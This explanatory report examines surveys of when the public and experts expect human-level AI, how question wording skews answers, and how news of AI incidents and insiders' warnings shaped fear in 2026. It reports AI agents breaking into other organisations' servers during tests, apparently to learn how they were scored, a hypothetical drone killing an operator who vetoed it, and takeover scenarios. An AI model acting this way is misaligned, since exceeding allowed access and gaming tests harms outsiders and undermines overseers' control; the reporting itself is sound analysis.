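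"Human level" also depends on which human a person has in mind. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, respondents said whether AI was better or worse at thinking than different kinds of people. "Better" led "worse" by 45 percentage points for the average toddler, 27 for a high school student and one for a college professor. A respondent who compares AI with a teenager could reasonably give a much earlier date than one who compares it with a professor.

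The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, asked Americans in 2023 when they expected advanced AI. The median American expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The researchers did not define these terms because they wanted a baseline of what people understood by them.

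These are the earliest dates in any of the surveys. Metaculus users at the time expected AGI in August 2032, about four times as far away as the public did. But on a Metaculus question with a weaker definition of AGI, the forecast was 2026, close to the public's answer. The public's two-year forecast ended in 2025, and nobody can say whether it was right, because that depends on what each respondent meant by AGI. Someone who meant a chatbot that can discuss any subject could say the forecast had already come true.

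### Why "never" won in Sweden

Most Swedes surveyed in 2024 did not believe AI would ever reach human level. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October that year, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 (25%) completed the survey. For each of six developments, respondents said whether AI would lead to it, and only those who said yes chose a time period.

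| AI will lead to | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| A very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

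More people expected mass unemployment than expected machines that could do every job. That is consistent with gradual automation, since AI could put many people out of work without being able to do every job.

More surprisingly, 34% expected an uncontrollable superintelligence, while only 28% expected machines that could do all jobs as well as humans. Random sampling alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The difference comes entirely from forecasts more than 20 years ahead, where twice as many people expected the superintelligence as expected the machines. About 23% expected each development within 20 years, and more people expected the machines than the superintelligence within ten.

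Films could explain part of this. The question about superintelligence comes close to describing Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, so respondents can easily think of an example. No equally famous film shows a machine that does every job in the economy. If films did have this effect, they mostly persuaded people that machines would escape control someday, not soon. The Swedish figures are also hard to reconcile with the broader claim that films make the public expect advanced AI too early. Fors Connolly and colleagues did not ask what people watched, so their survey can't test either idea.

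The wording of the two questions may be enough to explain the difference in answers. People asked about "all types of jobs" may look for exceptions, and anyone who thinks of a midwife, a priest or a hairdresser can quickly answer "never". People can also consistently expect a superintelligence but not a machine that can do all jobs, because a superintelligence could escape human control without being able to do them all. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their question made people more sceptical, because it resembles the question about occupations that led AI researchers to give late dates.

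The Swedes' views were closer to those researchers' than the word "never" suggests. Adamczewski reports that when the survey asked researchers in 2023 how likely it was that machines could do every occupation within 50 years, the median answer was 10%. A researcher who gave such a low probability might well have said no too if asked for a yes or no.

The superintelligence question also mentions a harm, and some people may have said yes to express a general worry about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort respondents into groups with similar answers. In the group they call ambivalent (42% of the sample), about two-thirds expected an uncontrollable superintelligence, and a similar proportion expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. In the optimistic group (47%), only 11% expected the superintelligence. Some of this pattern arises because the method used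 the superintelligence answers to form the groups, but it fits the idea that people answered partly according to how they feel about AI. The question about doing all jobs mentions neither a benefit nor a harm, so these feelings would influence fewer of its answers.

An American survey with different wording produced the opposite order. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The poll described "expert-level AI" as performing as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Neither description required machines to do every job, and the second did not mention a loss of control. 75% of respondents thought someone would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought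 someone would develop superhuman AI.

The surveys differ in country, year and sampling method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the Swedish wording. The comparison does make wording the more likely explanation, because Americans have seen the same films and still put the two developments in the expected order when the questions matched. Film imagery could also have added a few points to the Swedish figure for superintelligence. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a sample the question with the words about losing control, and the other half the question without them.

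Support for "never" also depends on how a pollster offers the answer. Very few of Bryson Gillette's respondents chose it for either kind of AI. But in a YouGov poll for Yahoo taken only three weeks later, 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). Yahoo's respondents rated a statement, and someone could call it "somewhat likely" while thinking the opposite fairly likely too. Bryson Gillette's respondents chose "never" or a period from a list, after reading that several companies were working on such systems.

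### A slow climb after human level

The American polls also provide some evidence about takeoff speed. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents expected it to follow that quickly, and respondents generally put superhuman AI much further off.

Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, reported a similar expectation. In their poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and people expected it to be significantly more intelligent by the end of the 2040s. That gap of roughly a decade is far longer than Skynet's three and a half weeks. Neither poll shows that films have taught Americans to expect machines to surpass them overnight.

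### Eight-hour software tasks by 2037

The clearest evidence that the public now expects advanced AI later than experts do comes from a much narrower question. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

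The three groups gave similar forecasts for the near future, perhaps because all of them started from the latest measured figure. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Mythos result passed the public's median while the survey was still running.

The public's two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037 is about 1.4 doublings in ten or eleven years, or one every seven to eight years. The experts' answers imply a doubling roughly every three years, and METR's measurements show one every four to seven months. The public medians come from separate questions, so no single person necessarily expects this slowdown, and some people may have allowed for a chance that progress stalls completely. But the two answers look more like separate guesses than one forecast of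 a trend.

LEAP's public sample is also unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute says that most of the sample's members, who number about 1,400, had been especially engaged participants in its earlier research. The institute weights their answers so that the group matches the American population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few people over 65, but not for the habits of people who enjoy answering forecasting questions.

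Across the first three rounds of LEAP in 2025, the same group's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

People who expect AI to advance more slowly are not always less informed. The experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the public expected 12%. The superforecasters, who have the best forecasting record of the three groups, expected only 8%, so by their estimate the public was slightly too optimistic.

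AI has progressed faster in mathematics than most experts predicted, and the public expected even slower progress. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has already declared its hardest tier saturated.

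### Did the public change its mind?

The 2018 and 2026 surveys covered different events and collected answers in different ways, so they don't establish that the public used to expect AI too early and now expects it too late.

| Survey | Event | Form of the answer | Public's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | HLMI | Chances by three fixed years | 50% by 2026 |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | AGI, undefined | Years from now | 2025 |
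| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Human level of intelligence | A date | 55% of people say by the end of the 2030s |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Machines that do all jobs | Yes or no, then a period | 72% say never |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | A year | 2037 |

Forecasts differ depending on whether people are asked for the chance of advanced AI by a fixed year or for the year by which it reaches a fixed chance. The 2023 expert survey put each version to half of the researchers. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years away, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. Adamczewski notes that this difference appears across the survey's milestones.

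Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about fixed years. Researchers give later dates when asked this way, but the public's date was still very early. The form of the question therefore doesn't explain the result if the public reacts to it as researchers do. But the public may react differently. Someone with no idea about HLMI might answer "50%" to mean "who knows?", and the analysis would treat this as a belief that HLMI has an even chance of arriving within ten years. Enough answers like this would pull the public's combined date towards the first year on the list, whatever that year was.

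Offering "never" as an answer has the opposite effect. A Swede who thought there was a 40% chance of machines ever doing all jobs would probably choose "will not", and the results would omit her 40%, which Zhang and Dafoe would have recorded. The median also depends on whether researchers include the people who answer "never". Among all respondents, the median answer is that machines will never do all jobs, but among those who expect it to happen, the median is 11 to 15 years away, or 2035 to 2039. Both summaries are accurate, but headlines based on them would give readers very different ideas of Swedish opinion.

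The median expert forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the one published in 2026. That shift alone cut the gap between the experts and Walsh's newspaper readers, whose median was 2039, from 22 years to three. It also cut the gap between the experts and GovAI's figure of 2026 from 35 years to 16.

Dupont and colleagues asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2024 when they expected human-level AI, and found almost no change. The share who expected it by the end of the 2030s was 56% in 2023 and 55% in 2024, even though 51% of the 2024 respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

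LEAP found a similar difference between the public and the specialists. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked people to rate how large AI's effects would be by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap widened mainly because the specialists raised their ratings. The question was about the size of AI's effects, so the answers are only indirect evidence of when people expect advanced AI, and nine months is a short time.

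The 2018 and 2026 answers conflict if they express settled beliefs. Someone who expected machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028 should also have expected them to handle eight-hour software tasks by then. The two polls that repeated a question show no loss of public confidence that would explain the conflict, so it is more likely that many people have no fixed timeline and work out an answer when surveyed, using whatever the question brings to mind. The claim that the public expects AI too soon fairly described the answers in 2018 but not the answers to LEAP's questions in 2026, and neither survey establishes that the public's beliefs changed.

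YouGov (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll, taken around the end of May, in which 48% of adults under 45 said that AI was already as good as humans or better at reasoning and thinking, compared with 31% of those aged 45 and over. For people who think AI has already caught up, a question about when it will do so makes little sense. If they give a very early date for human-level AI, they may be describing how they see AI today rather than making a forecast.

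## How incidents and insiders' warnings affect public fear

If people often form their views on AI when a pollster asks, recent news may influence them more than *The Terminator* (1984). In the summer of 2026, the news included AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers and researchers warning of human extinction. Two of the best-known earlier newspaper reports of machine revolts, from 2017 and 2023, were wrong.

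### Two revolts that did not happen

In June 2017, Facebook researchers published a study of chatbots that learned to bargain. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. The researchers trained the bots on negotiations between people, then had them practise against each other and rewarded good deals. The reward did not depend on proper English, so some bots began to write phrases like "balls have zero to me to me to me". A bot that wrote like this could not bargain with people, so the researchers adjusted the training to keep its English readable.

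By the end of July, news sites were reporting that Facebook had shut down its AI after it invented a secret language. Some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied in a public post that programs often find odd ways to earn a reward, and that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down AI. The fact-checking site Snopes soon rated the story false, but it was still spreading on social media four years later, when USA Today published another correction.

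At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles but needed a human operator's permission to fire. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The society published a summary, and in early June news outlets around the world reported the test as real.

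The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the test to see that the outcome was plausible.

This correction spread faster than Facebook's. It came within days, news outlets covered it, and VICE rewrote its headline to say that the official had misspoken. But nobody measured how many people who read the first version also saw the second. Those who missed it believe in a test that never took place, although researchers do study the problem it illustrates, which is that a system designed to maximize points may treat a person's veto as an obstacle. The Facebook case was less serious because the bots had only stopped writing grammatical sentences.

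### What held up in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, according to *AI industry debate*, an Associated Press (AP) explainer in The Korea Times. Meta described a similar case in early August.

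Unlike the earlier accounts, these held up under scrutiny. Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR, the group that measures time horizons, investigated it independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

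The incidents showed that current systems can go well beyond their assigned task and harm outsiders without anyone telling them to. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first what was happening. The incidents did not show that an AI system could hold out against its owners, redesign itself or seek power over people. Some observers also pointed out that people had switched off some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. That makes the tests a poor guide to how the products behave for ordinary customers, though a careless employee or a thief might switch off the same safeguards.

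In September, AP cited the overall judgement of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report predates the July break-ins, since the Irish Times quoted from it in March. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who objects to Terminator references, gave a more recent opinion in *Doomsday tech*, an AFP explainer that Prothom Alo published in September. He stressed that fears of extinction do not concern current systems.

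Insiders also issued warnings that month. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down.

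Coxon and Hubinger have seen more of this technology than most people, so their opinions deserve attention. But the break-ins support only the first part of their argument, that AI systems can act outside the limits people set. AI would cause extinction only if it also became far more capable, people failed to control it, and it acted in a way that killed everyone.

### Six months, two years, ten years

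In its explainer, AP wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable it is to fear a catastrophe. It added that there was no widely accepted estimate of how soon one might happen and no consensus on how likely it was. The same article opened with a much more specific warning from Amodei, and other warnings that month also included time limits.

| Who | What might happen | When | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
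| Amodei | A swarm of AI agents becomes able to take over the internet | In six months to a year, without more safeguards | None |
| Russell | Human misuse of AI, which he considers a higher risk than runaway AI for now | In the next year or two | None |
| Coxon | AI causes human extinction | Within the next decade | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |

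Amodei's prediction has the shortest deadline of the four, but it describes the mildest event. A second AP explainer, *How AI could put humanity at risk* in the Los Angeles Times, describes his scenario as a network of hijacked computers that might cause billions of dollars in damage. Attacks on power grids or banks could kill people, but "might not spell the end of humanity". Some experts thought even this was far-fetched, because the internet is so divided. A hurried reader who combined Amodei's date with Coxon's outcome would expect extinction within a year, which none of the four predicted.

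The word "decade" can also mislead. AFP quoted Coxon as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is about four years away. AP reported his own estimate as a 10% chance within the next decade, which runs to 2036. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about what could happen and the second is a probability over a longer period, but a headline writer could easily confuse them.

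If AI must first become powerful enough to kill everyone, Hubinger's figure implies that he sees at least a 10% chance of it becoming that powerful within ten years. He could put that chance at 12% or at 90%. At 12%, he would expect such AI to arrive after 2036, if at all, and to be extremely dangerous if it came sooner. At 90%, he would expect it by 2036 but think people would probably survive.

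The three explainers describe how particular catastrophes might happen, but none discusses takeoff speed, the subject of the long dispute over AI that improves itself. The Los Angeles Times cites a 2025 RAND report, which concluded that strict safeguards in the command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. RAND thought this could change if armed forces gave AI a role in the decision, as the American military does with Skynet in *Terminator 2*, or if AI gained access without permission. In RAND's scenario for an engineered disease, people still plan and carry out the attack.

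### What the sceptics dispute

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told AP that the arguments for doomsday "just don't really hold water". He called them science fiction and said they help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people.

Other sceptics attribute the warnings to financial motives. AFP reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expected to sell shares to the public soon, and that alarming warnings can make their products look powerful and worth investing in. This gives the companies a motive to exaggerate, but doesn't show that they have. The financial explanation also fits Coxon poorly, since NDTV (September 2026) reported that he left before his equity vested.

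Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages for doomsday are "absolutely unscientific". No comparable event has ever happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Hubinger's 10% can only express his own judgement, and a colleague with the same information might say 1% or 40%. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to treat the risk as zero. Abbass does not dismiss the risk either. He thinks people can still control the situation, but he wants governments to regulate AI and adapt their rules as it develops.

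Russell agrees with the sceptics about today's systems but not about future ones. When people ask how a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, he replies that chimpanzees probably couldn't explain how humans might wipe them out. The reply is fair, but it makes the danger hard to test because it describes no mechanism that anyone could check. Coxon has admitted that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". People who hear the warning without a scenario may imagine one from a film.

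AFP also repeats the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses and discrimination. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that readers were distracted in this way.

### 27%, 63% or 73%

Between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's call, the research company Public First polled Americans about the risk for Politico. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 adults who answered online thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These three groups make up the 63% who, in Politico's words, "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

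The largest of these three groups chose the mildest answer. If Politico had counted only a significant or almost certain risk, the figure would have been 37%. Neither number measures fear, because a person can think a risk is moderate and rarely worry about it. Yet Futurism headlined its article on the poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The summary of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) wrongly said that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk, although 37 of the 63 percentage points came from people who thought the risk was greater.

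Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, ten points more than in Politico's poll. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Because the question contained both "could" and "potentially", someone who puts the risk at 1% can reasonably say she is somewhat concerned. So the extra ten points do not mean that people became more worried after Politico's poll.

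Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The poll ran between 29 May and 3 June, before the July break-ins. The gap between its 27% and Politico's 63% could come entirely from the wording, because "likely" is a far stronger word than "moderate risk", so the two polls don't show that the break-ins more than doubled public fear.

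### People with AI, or AI by itself

Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Most respondents therefore ranked the dangers as Russell did for the next year or two, with human misuse ahead of the kind of machine takeover shown in the Terminator films.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, since Quinnipiac asked people to choose, and someone who picked human misuse may also worry about AI acting on its own.

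Support for slowing AI down also depends on the options a poll offers. Politico reported that 48% favoured a pause in developing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development and 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's poll had no option for slowing down without stopping, which may explain why 31% chose continuing there while only 13% called slowing down bad in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

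Two Russian organisations, Naked Science and Russian Field, asked 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% mostly justified, while 31% called them exaggerated. The article gives the combined share who called them justified as "over 60%", but its figures add up to 59%.

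In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60, according to an October poll by AP and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Russians may differ from Americans, or older people may worry more about control and younger people more about pace. The polls used different questions, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

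### The few questions that pollsters repeated

To find out whether the public became more afraid, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after the events. Few did.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
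| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI could end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The Reuters/Ipsos question is the only one in the table asked just before and just after the September warnings. The September figure was three points above August's and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But the rise may be chance, because if the August poll was similar in size to September's, each has a margin of error of about three points and the change between them has a margin of about four. The question is also about AI's effect on society now, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing her answer.

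Quinnipiac asked another question in both March and September, a period that includes the July break-ins and the September warnings. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People may have learned about the break-ins without seeing any connection to their own daily lives.

In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the largest change is among liberals, whose concern rose by 19 percentage points in three years. Two readings that far apart can't show when the rise happened, but Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) suggests that much of it may have come before the July break-ins. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63%. Among conservative Republicans, the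 share fell by 14 points.

Pew asked about AI in daily life, not extinction, so its results cannot show exactly when YouGov's numbers changed, but they do show that many liberals were turning against AI before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. President Trump's support for fast AI development is one plausible reason, because voters often dislike what the other party's leader promotes, though Pew's figures do not test that explanation.

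The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, though a steady average can hide large changes. The share had risen from 38% in 2022, as ChatGPT came into wide use.

Republicans had earlier been more worried than voters overall about an AI takeover. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, as were 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters (Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). By late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Democrats may have become more worried than Republicans during those months. The phrase "take control of humans" may also alarm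 conservatives more than "AI risks" does.

The timing of a survey can matter as much as its wording. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI has entered the top ten American fears for the first time, in an annual survey by Chapman University. The September warnings can't explain this result, because the interviews took place between 7 and 21 April. This was also the first year in which the survey included questions specifically about AI fears, so AI could hardly have ranked in the top ten before. The AI fears in the top ten were harm to politics (52%) and to the economy (50%), not a machine uprising.

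Even if fear clearly rose in September, the cause would be unclear. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's appeal and the news of the break-ins reached the public within about two months, during an election campaign in which candidates were also arguing about data centres and jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Comparing them with the other 31% would not isolate the effect of the news, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to follow it, just as they may be more likely to watch science fiction.

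When news breaks during a survey, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing people who answered just before it with people who answered just after, when little else had changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same core questions, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. The second nearly allowed such a comparison, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so only the last few days of interviews came after the news, and people who answer in a survey's final days may differ from those who answer at once. The surveys are more useful as a baseline. If Annenberg repeats the questions, it will have two sets of answers from before nearly all the news and one from after it.

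### Worry without a date

Politico wrote about what AI could do "one day", Fox News asked what it would do "eventually", and Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems. Like the "someday" in Obozintsev's question to her students, these words don't specify a date.

This may help to explain a puzzle in The Argument's poll, in which people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than voters as a whole to treat it as a priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, while about 2% thought it was likely and did name AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with 6% of all voters.

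Jain's headline describes this as not caring, but a voter who expects extinction in a hundred years might care a great deal and still vote on food prices this November. Others may doubt that any politician can prevent it, or may have said "likely" without much thought. To count the first group, the pollsters would have to ask people when they expect extinction.

People's opinions about the pace of AI development are also weak evidence of when they expect human-level AI. In the AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2080 can still think that chatbots entered schools too fast.

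The October figure also doesn't show that the summer's events changed opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% already said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and a YouGov poll in May found 71%. Pew counted 16% as not sure, while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC results lacked an opinion. Excluding the unsure group would raise Pew's figure to 75%. Depending on whether that group is counted, opinion either stayed the same or became less critical of AI's speed between February and October, but the change in pollster makes both readings doubtful.

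*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from March, reports that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This shows that many people had expected slower progress, but it doesn't show what they expected to happen next. Someone surprised by recent progress may move her forecast earlier, or may decide that progress will now slow down.

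Some pollsters include a time limit in their questions. Fox News found in March that 53% of voters thought AI would change the way we live a lot in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Pew found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Almost all of that change came from Democrats, whose figure rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican figure slipped from 70% to 68%. The increases in both polls came before the July break-ins and fit gradual automation better than a sudden takeover, though neither question specifies how capable AI would have to become.

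Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to AP for its October story, brought up both automation and machine takeover. His main worry is losing his job, and he can imagine self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He gave no date for either. A pollster who recorded only that he was concerned about AI would miss the difference between the two fears, and he might give very different answers if asked when he expected each one to happen.

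Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a better design in April 2023, when it asked 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction from AI within 10 years and within 50. Someone who answers 1% for the shorter period and 10% for the longer one places nine-tenths of the risk more than ten years away. A single question about whether AI could destroy humanity would not reveal this. If pollsters had repeated both questions in September 2026, they could have seen whether the warnings made people expect a catastrophe sooner or only made them think it more likely eventually.

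## How researchers publish and revise their forecasts

AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when advances will arrive. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, so it is better evidence of what *Life*'s readers were told than of what he believed.

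For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that many placed it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. The collection probably leans towards early dates, because someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to publish a year for it.

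More recent forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Few of LEAP's experts thought AI would master the FrontierMath problems by 2030, but it has already mastered the hardest tier. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, people's predictions of AI's progress during 2025 were wrong in both directions. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned. A reader therefore can't correct researchers' forecasts by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

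### Myths about dates and robots

Some organisations try to correct the public with lists of myths. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute says it is a mistake to be sure that superhuman AI will arrive this century, or to be sure that it won't.

The institute argues against the first by citing the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Minsky and three colleagues thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. They promised progress on "one or more" of these problems, so their failure was milder than Simon's. To argue against the second, the institute cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

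The institute concludes that experts disagree and nobody knows. At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers gave a median date of 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. The institute's conclusion is a fair answer to someone who is certain, but it gives little help to someone who has to plan. Probabilities are useful even when the outcome is unknown, just as it helps to know whether the chance of rain tomorrow is 10% or 90%.

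Lists of myths also go out of date. The institute lists as a myth the idea that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away, and says most of them expect it to take decades. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear a catastrophe from AI now generally agree that the most extreme risks are probably a few years away.

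The institute's discussion of robots is less dated. The institute describes a typical headline, in which Stephen Hawking warns of the rise of robots, above a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. It argues that an AI doesn't need a robot body, consciousness or malice to be dangerous. A superhuman AI with an internet connection could make money on financial markets and pay people to act for it. It could also harm people without hating them, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam can flood an ants' nest without hating the ants.

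This replaces the Terminator's body but keeps the disaster, so a reader who had found the metal skull slightly silly might end up more frightened. It also doesn't change how fast the takeover happens, so someone could stop picturing a metal skeleton and still expect machines to take over in an afternoon.

The AI Myths project includes *Superintelligence is coming soon* in its list of myths, arguing that many ideas about superintelligence rest on misconceptions about technology and human intelligence. Its examples of "wild sci-fi stories" include AI that writes award-winning literature and AI that enslaves humanity, although the first would be a much smaller step than the second.

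One list therefore treats the date of superhuman AI as an open question, while the other treats an early date as a mistake. The word "myth" suits a claim that evidence has settled, such as the idea that software needs a body to do harm, but it is a poor label for a forecast because it implies that experts have stopped arguing about it.

### A story with a year in its title

Forecasts of advanced AI are often too vague to picture or check. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project tried to fix this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI gets steadily better at helping with AI research. During 2027, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows down.

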